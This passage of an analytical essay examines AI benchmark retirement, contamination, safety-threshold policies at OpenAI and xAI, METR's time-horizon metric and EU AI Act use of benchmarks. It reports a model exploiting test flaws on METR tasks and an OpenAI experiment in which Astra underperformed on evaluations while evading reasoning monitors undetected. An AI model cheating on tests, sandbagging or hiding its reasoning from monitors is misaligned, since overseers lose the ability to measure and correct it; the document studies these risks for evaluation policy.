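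The criteria don't determine how much of a benchmark to deprecate. San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full deprecation from partial deprecation, in which the makers repair a benchmark or remove only the bad items. They suggest that a partial remedy, such as deleting leaked items, may be enough for contamination, but that invalidated assumptions usually call for full deprecation. SWE-bench Verified has both problems. Full deprecation seems the better choice because every task comes from a public project, which makes the leaked items hard to separate from the rest.

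The paper sets no thresholds and compares the criteria to case law, in which precedents build up over time. Leaving out thresholds is sensible because the same error rate matters far more when scores are close than when they are far apart. But it also lets a developer whose model does well on a benchmark always argue that the benchmark's faults are not yet serious enough to act on.

San Joaquin and colleagues also set out three steps for retiring a benchmark. The first is to assess which parts of it are still valid. The second is to report the reasons for retiring it, the timetable, the alternatives and how to interpret old scores. The third is to notify users by putting the notice where they will see it, ideally where the benchmark was originally published, much as a journal marks a retracted article.

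OpenAI assessed the hardest tasks in detail, explained its reasons and named an alternative. But it did not set a timetable, correct the old scores or publish its verdict on each task, which would have let others correct the scores. Whether users were notified depended on what other organisations did with the news. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but its page for the benchmark still shows scores and repeats the estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

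Advice about replacement benchmarks can quickly become outdated. The paper includes a partly fictional sample report that retires most of the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and directs users to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI retired Verified three months after that date.

### Lost comparisons and missing authority

SWE-bench Verified scores were already less comparable than they looked, which weakens the common argument that old benchmarks should be kept so that new models can be compared with old ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks did not run reliably on their systems. Epoch uses 484. These omissions probably make little difference, but the harness can matter much more. On 12 February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch upgraded its harness and token limits. Scores rose significantly, and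 Epoch had to test the main models again.

Rescoring models, as Epoch did for FrontierMath, is a better way to continue a series of scores than keeping a flawed test, but it costs money and requires the old models to still be available. The expense may also make an organisation slow to give up a benchmark. Epoch had just paid for a major upgrade when OpenAI declared the test obsolete.

Deciding who has the authority to retire a benchmark is harder. OpenAI had built the Verified set with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench, who run the official leaderboard. OpenAI could not close that leaderboard or stop Anthropic from quoting a score. San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting government agencies, industry panels or public-interest groups publish lists of deprecated benchmarks if a benchmark's makers refuse to act or have moved on. The makers would have a right of appeal. Conferences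 could discourage the use of listed benchmarks in papers, and agencies could discourage their use in evaluating commercial models.

A list like that would also make it easier for a developer to be the first to stop reporting a benchmark, because it wouldn't have to justify a missing score if a respected body had listed the benchmark. However, the publisher would have to keep the list up to date, and could repeat OpenAI's mistake of recommending a replacement before anyone had audited it.

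### Whether the retiring developer benefits

OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmarks it judges. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with openly available models. According to a May 2026 summary on Epoch's mathematics page, Anthropic's models also tend to do better on software-engineering benchmarks than their general ability would predict. In September, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on Epoch's software-engineering index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI therefore loses less than Anthropic would by giving up a famous coding benchmark.

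But the evidence for such a motive is weak. OpenAI's main example of contamination was its own model, and its second retraction was embarrassing. It also published unfavourable coding results on its launch page, where a Claude model is slightly ahead of Astra in three of the six coding comparisons.

OpenAI could have unintentionally favoured its own models by looking for flaws only among tasks that o3 had trouble with. Deleting the 82 flawed tasks would remove few of o3's successes, because o3 rarely or only sometimes solved them, but it would remove more from a rival that had solved more of them. Auditing only the failures of one company's model will tend to produce a cleaned-up benchmark on which that model looks better. A random sample of tasks, or a sample drawn from the failures of several companies' models, would avoid this.

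### An audit trail for each score

Ganhotra's proposal doesn't depend on anyone having the authority to retire a benchmark. He wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail that tells readers:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated requirements the tests enforce
- what the developer or operator did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- what the model scores on any cleaner subset

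He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

The second score is probably the most useful item on the list. In an invented example, model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 395, so A leads by 80% to 79%. But A passed 30 of the 82 flawed tasks, and B passed only 10. On the remaining 418 tasks, B leads with 385 solved (92.1%) to A's 370 (88.5%). A reader with both scores would see that A's lead depended on tasks that a model can hardly pass without inside knowledge or a lucky guess. Developers need to know which tasks are flawed to calculate the second score, and Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels for either benchmark.

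Developers have started to disclose possible memorisation. They did so in footnotes to the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores, but left the headline numbers unchanged. Ganhotra describes an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. That director is unlikely to see a footnote on the developer's website unless the salesperson copies it into the presentation, and the salesperson has an incentive to leave it out.

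## Benchmark scores in companies' safety thresholds

Developers publish scores in launch announcements to attract customers, but they also test models to find out whether they are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Many developers have published a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

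OpenAI relies on judgement informed by benchmark scores, whereas xAI first set fixed numerical limits and later dropped them.

### Which thresholds depend on a score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI wants to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

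The thresholds describe what a model can do and contain no test scores. For example, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice" who wants to create a known threat meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

Next, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then reads the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or testing by human experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

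The table sets these thresholds beside two versions of xAI's policy, from December 2025 and June 2026.

| Threshold or limit | What it describes | Role of a score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Meaningful help for a novice creating a known threat | Informs a judgement | Written by experts in the field |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help for an expert creating a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can make one itself with the right equipment | Informs a judgement | Written by experts in the field |
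| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automated attacks on fairly well-protected targets, or automated discovery and use of security flaws | Informs a judgement | Not named in the framework |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack | Informs a judgement | Public and internal, in the one case so far |
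| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Informs a judgement | Not named in the framework |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research | Informs a judgement | Not named in the framework |
| xAI (2025), honesty | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark | Decides | Public |
| xAI (2025), biology and chemistry | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Decides | Internal |
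| xAI (2025), cyberattacks | Less skill than a human professional | Informs a judgement | Run by outside assessors |
| xAI (2026), all risk areas | "Acceptable" risk, with a safety margin | Informs a judgement | Public and internal, none named |

A score on a public benchmark is the deciding factor in only one of the ten rows, and xAI has since removed that limit. No row depends on a model's rank on Arena, its score on a composite index or its place on any other public leaderboard.

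Public leaderboards are a poor basis for safety thresholds. A rank shows how a model compares with others, but all the models on a leaderboard could be dangerous, or none of them. Public leaderboards also mostly test released models, which refuse many dangerous requests. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

A threshold can contain a number without depending on a test score. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement is Critical if AI makes a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The company would have to measure that pace from its own research.

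### xAI's numerical limits

xAI (2025) announced "quantitative thresholds" in its first framework, dated August. The December update, also by xAI (2025), contained two of them. The company would release a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 1 in 2 and it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when a prompt pressures it to lie. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post introducing the test, describes 1,000 public scenarios. On a set of that size, a model could lie in 499 scenarios and still meet xAI's limit. The margin of error near the limit is about 3 points, so a measured lying rate of 48% would not establish that the true rate was below half.

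The limit was also supposed to guard against people losing control of an AI system. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A low dishonesty rate could be some evidence about a model's tendency to deceive, but it doesn't show whether the model would resist being shut down or carry out a long plan against its operator's wishes. This is a failure of construct validity, which a stricter limit would not have fixed.

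A developer could also change the result by adding one sentence to the model's instructions. The MASK Benchmark reports that instructing models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%. With that improvement, a model that lies in 55% of scenarios would pass under either reading of the figure. If 12% means percentage points, its dishonesty rate falls to 43%. If it means 12% of the model's honesty rate, honesty rises from 45% to 50.4%, so dishonesty falls to 49.6%.

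xAI already gave its models an instruction not to deceive people, and a test with that instruction is a fair test of a chatbot that always has it. But business customers who connect to a model through an API often write their own instructions, and the test would then describe a different product.

The second limit used an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test measured whether the model refused to answer, not how much it could help if it did answer. Its precision also depends on the number of questions. If the test had 200 restricted questions and the model answered 8, the rate would be 4% with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true rate could easily be above the 5% limit. Outsiders could not repeat the test because the questions were private.

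xAI also listed four public tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on practical laboratory problems, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test about biological, chemical and cyber threats. It set no limits for these, but planned to tie more thresholds to benchmarks.

The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June contains no numerical limits and does not name the MASK benchmark. The company now compares risks with unpublished "risk tiers", and the final decision "reflects an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". OpenAI's framework has a very similar sentence.

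Six weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the new model was below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge. The card refers readers to the June framework, which gives no numbers to compare with the scores. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT and 90.0% on the biology part of WMDP. If xAI has a cutoff for VCT, it must be above 67.4%, but readers can't find out how far above or why.

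xAI takes the scores to mean that the model gives limited help to "an already-trained actor". OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, who have more to learn from a model. Even if xAI is right about trained people, its conclusion doesn't settle whether Grok 4.6 would reach OpenAI's threshold.

The card still includes a version of MASK, "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is sensible, since playing a role isn't lying. Grok 4.6 had a dishonesty rate of 1.90% on this version, according to a correction made to the card on 17 August, five days after its release. The card doesn't give a score under the original grading, so it is unclear how much of the low rate comes from the change.

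Grok 4.6 would probably have met both of the old limits. It scored low on the regraded MASK and refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal biology and chemistry tests, though the 1-in-20 limit may have been based on a different test. So there is no sign that xAI dropped the limits to get this model released. But dropping them removed the only rule that people outside the company could have checked with a public dataset.

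### How a test rules out a danger

The indicative thresholds in OpenAI's framework can work as rule-out tests. The procedure has four steps.

1. The company chooses a task that any model capable of causing the harm should be able to do, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.
2. It sets a cutoff before it tests the model.
3. It tries to get the best performance that the model can give. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version that rarely refuses.
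4. If the score is below the cutoff, the company concludes that the model is below the capability threshold. If the score is above it, the company needs other evidence.

A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the task is only one part of causing harm. Someone who can find a mistake in a protocol may still be unable to obtain the materials or carry out the work.

A calculation shows how much a result should change the company's mind. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Let a be the chance that a dangerous model scores above the cutoff, and b the chance that a harmless one does. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous is

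P(dangerous | low score) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The table uses invented numbers, with p at 10% in each row.

| Condition of the test | a | b | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 95% | 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| Weak elicitation | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Saturated | 99% | 99% | 10% | 10% |

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and settings to draw out what a model can do. When testers do this badly, a dangerous model is more likely to score low, so a low score is less reassuring. In the example, the remaining risk is about eight times as high as with a good test.

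Saturation causes a different problem, because nearly every model now scores above the cutoff, whether or not it is harmless. The result therefore doesn't change the company's initial estimate of 10%.

If a task tests skills that a dangerous model needs but harmless models now have too, a company can't fix the threshold just by raising the cutoff. Whether a model passes a 99% cutoff depends mostly on errors in the answer key. The company needs a task that is closer to the harm itself, but such tasks are usually slower and more expensive to run, and they may be dangerous.

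### What OpenAI did when tests stopped ruling things out

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved every task on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so the perfect score didn't prove that the model had a dangerous capability, but it couldn't rule one out.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It based this on internal tests and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification, and that OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025 when its models began to show advanced biology skills. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February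 2026.

In these precautionary decisions, the company applies safeguards once no available test can give a reassuring result, without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. This is a reasonable use of a saturated test, as long as the company accepts that it will reach the same decision for every later model until somebody builds a better test.

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI then looked for direct evidence by building an internal version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public recently, so they were less likely to be in the training data. Astra took control of the software much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

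Twenty tasks would be a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that solved half of them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. This matters much less when testing whether a model can do something at all, since one working attack through a previously unknown flaw proves the ability, whatever the model's average score.

Expert-led assessments provided the strongest evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

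That conclusion still required judgement, because it didn't follow directly from any score. The first definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI's public account gives detailed results only for one browser, one operating system and V8. The results plausibly extend to "many" systems, since the same skills apply to other software.

Internal tests also become saturated, but a developer can retire them on its own. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI drops two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other content because recent models had saturated them. The payoff table for reporting a flawed benchmark doesn't apply here, since no rival gains if OpenAI stops using a private test. Outside readers, however, lose a series of scores they could compare across models.

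### Measuring the work instead of a test

To assess a model's effect on AI research, a company can track its own research progress instead of testing the model on a benchmark. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, checking whether its research had accelerated twofold and stayed that fast.

This measure avoids some of the faults of benchmarks. It has no answer key to leak, and a model can't saturate it just by getting better at exam questions. A score on a coding benchmark would be a poor substitute. Suppose programming takes 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes it four times as fast. Programming then takes 15% of the original time and everything else still takes 40%, so the project takes 55% as long as before. The acceleration is about 1.8, below Anthropic's threshold, even though the model may have a near-perfect score on the coding benchmark.

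Working out what caused an acceleration is difficult. If a company's research output doubles while its staff grows by half, output per person has risen by only a third. More computing power or a few good ideas could explain that increase as well as AI could. Nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without its models, so estimates of AI's contribution depend on staff surveys, records of work or comparisons with earlier years. People outside the company have almost none of this information.

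Requiring the acceleration to be "sustained" keeps a company from overreacting to one good month, but it also delays the answer. If the company waits six months to see whether a twofold acceleration lasts, it will by then have done about as much research as used to take a year. This delay weakens a threshold meant to give warning, so a company would be wise to prepare the safeguards before the evidence is complete.

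### METR's time horizon and a model that cheats

METR has tried to express a model's ability to work alone in a unit that people can understand. It estimates how long each of many tasks takes a skilled person, has the model attempt them, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

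where t is the time that the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If β is 1 and the horizon is 10 hours, the model succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, 80% of 2.5-hour tasks, and 20% of 40-hour tasks. So a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can safely leave the model alone for 10 hours, or that the model can't do a 40-hour task. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

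A time horizon has no ceiling in principle, and a limit such as "40 hours" is easier to discuss than 73% on a coding test. Both are advantages for a capability threshold, but small changes in method can move a model across it. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If a company had set a threshold of 40 hours, such a correction could have moved an unchanged model from 45 hours to 36, below the threshold.

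GPT-5.6 Sol is a far more extreme case. When METR tested it in June 2026, the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the tasks as intended. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | Against an invented 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | Below |
| Between the two extremes | 71 hours | Above |
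| As successes | Over 270 hours | Above |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures exceed that limit. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule has a much larger effect than the March correction.

Counting shortcuts as failures gives the lowest score. That score would be the fairest one to publish on a leaderboard, because a model shouldn't get credit for work it didn't do, but it is the least cautious one to use for a safety threshold. A model that takes a shortcut may still have been able to do the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. A model that can find flaws in a test may also find flaws in safeguards.

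Counting every shortcut as a success makes the opposite mistake, because it credits the model with skills that nobody saw. A company with a 40-hour threshold would have to conclude that METR's test can't rule out the capability, then fix the flaws in the tasks and test again. In the meantime, the precautionary choice would be to treat the model as above the threshold.

### Errors that cause false alarms and errors that miss a danger

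A fault in a test can make a company too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on what the test measures. A test of dangerous ability triggers a warning when the score is high, while a limit on bad behaviour, such as xAI's limit on MASK, triggers one when the model misbehaves too often.

| Fault | Test of dangerous ability | Limit on bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | The model looks more capable, and safeguards may come too early | The model may have learned to behave well on those questions, and release may come too early |
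| Weak elicitation | Testers miss an ability that attackers could bring out | Testers miss bad behaviour that users could bring out |
| Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test | The model may underperform and hide an ability | The model may behave well only during the test |

Contamination is therefore fairly safe in ExploitBench, where it could have caused a false alarm, but dangerous in MASK. All 1,000 MASK scenarios are public, so a model trained on them could easily pass xAI's old limit and still deceive people in other situations.

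The problem in the last row worries developers as well as their critics. xAI warned that a system may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it can recognise a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations while evading the monitors that read its written reasoning, Astra succeeded undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can hide an ability, but they don't show that it has done so without being told to.

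This weakens any conclusion that a model of this kind *lacks* a capability, but it doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working attack. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should respond to deliberate underperformance either by finding a way to overcome it or by using a cautious upper estimate of the score. If a model scores 42% on a test with a cutoff of 50%, and the testers think underperformance could have hidden as much as 15 points, they should compare 57% with the cutoff, and the test no longer rules the capability out. But if the model can avoid detection, the testers have little evidence on which to base the 15-point estimate.

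OpenAI also treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. People may find better prompts and tools after the release, so a model that was below a threshold at release could later exceed it with the same weights. When that happens, a leaderboard can add a new entry, but a company that has already released the model may have to withdraw it or add safeguards.

False alarms have real costs too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If a missed danger costs L and unnecessary safeguards cost C, a company should apply the safeguards when

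p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is now the chance of danger after all the tests. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever p is above about 1%. In the earlier example, a low score on a test that works well leaves a 0.7% chance of danger, so the company can do without them. After a low score with weak elicitation the chance is 5%, and with a saturated test it is 10%, so in both cases the company should apply them. This is the logic of "cannot rule out", although OpenAI doesn't put numbers on it.

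### Judgement or a fixed number

Developers argue that a fixed score is too crude a rule for deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI wants its advisers to consider how sound a test is as well as what the model scored. A rule that 90% on ExploitBench means Critical would also have rated Astra Critical, but it would have relied on a score that OpenAI had reason to doubt, since it suspected that the model had seen some of the answers. The same rule might rate another contaminated model Critical even if that model lacked the ability being tested.

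xAI made a broader argument while it still had numerical limits. It is hard to predict every use of a general-purpose AI model, it wrote, so the standard methods of managing risk in fields such as aerospace don't transfer easily. It also reserved the right to replace its benchmarks as better ones appeared. In view of how quickly SWE-bench Pro went from recommended replacement to retracted, this is a sensible precaution. A company that had written a score on that benchmark into its safety policy would have been stuck with it.

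A fixed threshold also gives a company a target. If release depends on a score below 5% on a known set of questions, the easiest way to pass may be to train the model to refuse those questions and others like them. Developers have the same incentive to train for the test when they compete on a leaderboard.

The academic literature gives developers some support. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, resistance to attack and the quality of a company's disclosures separately instead of combining them in one safety score. But the survey also notes that while a system card is good evidence of which tests a developer says it ran, it is not independent evidence that the developer's model is safer than others.

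Critics reply that judgement is very hard to check. A commentator on *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor, but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the parts on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work. The same objection applies to the indicative thresholds, which OpenAI sets in advance but does not list in the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model crossed a threshold and the advisers overruled that result.

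The timing of the Astra decision illustrates the problem. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. From 7 August, Astra was only a possible Critical model. OpenAI paused the work that didn't meet its stricter controls and continued some smaller projects. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and published the system card for its release two days later. By then, it had decided the safeguards were sufficient.

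The evidence may have taken that long to collect, since the expert assessments were difficult and OpenAI had warned the public more than three weeks earlier. But OpenAI decided both when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough. Without a cutoff published in advance, outsiders could not tell whether the company was gathering evidence or waiting until the answer was convenient.

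Judgement can also lead a company to delay a release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a single cutoff, a safety case can include unreliable scores and explain why they should or shouldn't count.

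xAI's limit on MASK shows that a number can be public, precise and easy to check without having much to do with the danger. Its current framework has the opposite problem, because the company can consider better evidence but readers can't see where the line is. A company could combine the two by publishing its cutoffs before it tests a model, reporting every result, and explaining in writing whenever it overrules one. It would keep the freedom to ignore a contaminated or saturated test, but would have to give its reasons in public.

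OpenAI has a chance to do this. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. The rewrite will matter beyond OpenAI's own decisions, because the company's document on how it meets new laws in California and the European Union describes the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

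## Benchmark scores in laws and government decisions

The laws that OpenAI's framework is meant to satisfy don't set a passing score on any benchmark. In California and the European Union, the amount of computation used to train a model mostly determines whether it faces the strictest rules. Benchmark scores matter in other parts of the EU system, such as when a developer argues that a large model is harmless or wants to skip an outside evaluation. China has a security standard for generative AI that does set pass rates.

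### How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

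Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The assessment of these capabilities should use suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The July 2026 version of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk names no particular benchmark.

In practice, the classification starts with training computation. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission regardless of its test scores.

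The developer can contest the classification under Article 52. With its notification, it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission then decides whether the arguments are convincing (EY, 2025). These arguments must be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

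Benchmark scores are obvious evidence for such an argument, but here the developer wants low scores, not the high ones it would want on a leaderboard. A clumsy prompt or a weak harness would help the developer's case by lowering the scores, while contamination would hurt it. The Commission would therefore need to check how hard the developer had tried to get a high score.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the types of input and output, and the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum score, so a high score can support a designation but doesn't require one.

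Under *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, any benchmark used in this way should be a "strong predictor" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Many benchmarks would be hard to justify by that standard, since only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

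### The power to add benchmarks

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt without a new law. In late July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25, and there was no sign that the Commission had added a benchmark.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", and it was unclear whether this ruled out new criteria in 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that two months later the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross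 the threshold within months.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. The experts who drafted its safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they doubted that the compute threshold would remain suitable.

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more models every year, including some well behind the leaders. The Commission could raise the threshold, but a higher one would miss any small model that was unusually capable for its size. Adding benchmarks could catch such a model, though the Commission would have to keep replacing tests as they leaked or became too easy. The need for replacements may be partly why it gave priority to reviewing the threshold.

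### A proposed formula

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published six studies by outside experts in October 2025. AI Watch expects them to inform how the Commission applies the Act, but they are not official positions of the JRC or the Commission (*New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025). One of the studies, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests combining benchmark scores into one number and comparing it with a reference model's result.

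They propose six benchmarks and work through an example with four: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA Diamond, on science; the hardest level of MATH; and HumanEval, on programming. If M, G, H and C are a model's scores on these tests, each between 0 and 1, the formula is

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30H + 1.98C − 5.25

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues applied it to more than 30 models and interpret the result as general capability. They use GPT-4o as the reference model but would let the regulator choose another. With GPT-4o, the cutoff is 0.99.

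Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 52% on MATH and 88% on HumanEval, and answers 95 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. The formula gives it 1.08, above the cutoff. With six fewer correct answers on GPQA Diamond, it would get 0.98, below the cutoff. The margin of error on that test alone is about 14 questions, so a model this close to the cutoff could fall on either side by chance.

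To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running the cheap tests first. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only models that passed these would take the expensive tests of AI agents. The percentages are only illustrations, but the design makes it easier to avoid classification. A developer whose model could score 66% on MMLU-Pro could skip the remaining tests by lowering that score by a little over a point.

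Hobbhahn and colleagues think developers would hesitate to underperform deliberately because customers would see the low scores. They would also forbid developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got a much better result with the same method, its result would replace the developer's.

The risk of a bad reputation deters developers only while customers still look at the benchmark. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified, so it would probably lose very little business over a low score. But developers have more reason to train on the test task when customers do watch the benchmark. A regulator that relied on this deterrent would therefore be basing the law on the benchmarks on which developers compete hardest.

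The proposed basket also became outdated quickly. Four months after the study came out, OpenAI asked developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which supplies 50 of the basket's tasks. The study calls GPQA Diamond "clearly not saturated" as of February 2025, but by September 2026 it no longer distinguished between the leading models.

The formula could still be useful if its benchmarks became saturated. A test on which every leading model scores 95% can't rank those models, but it can show that they are far above a cutoff set at GPT-4o's level. Saturation would become a problem if the regulator raised the cutoff to the leading models' level.

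That could easily happen, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and accept that some models would leave the class as the cutoff rose. But a model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear. The formula measures how close a model is to the frontier, which is only indirectly related to how dangerous it is.

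Updates every six months would also be hard to carry out through delegated acts, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to each act and can extend that period by another three. The Commission could instead list the benchmarks in guidelines, which are easier to revise but not binding in the same way.

### Adding tests of harm

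In a second JRC study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model can score below the leaders on general tests and still be good at helping with a cyberattack. He recommends classifying models by both their general capability and their results on safety benchmarks, which directly test for harmful behaviour or dangerous skills.

In his version, every model first takes cheap tests of general capability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score low and show no warning signs usually need no further testing. More capable models, and any meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, then take tests for specific dangers. This process could still miss a model that has low general capability but is unusually good at biology, unless its developer intends it for a sensitive use.

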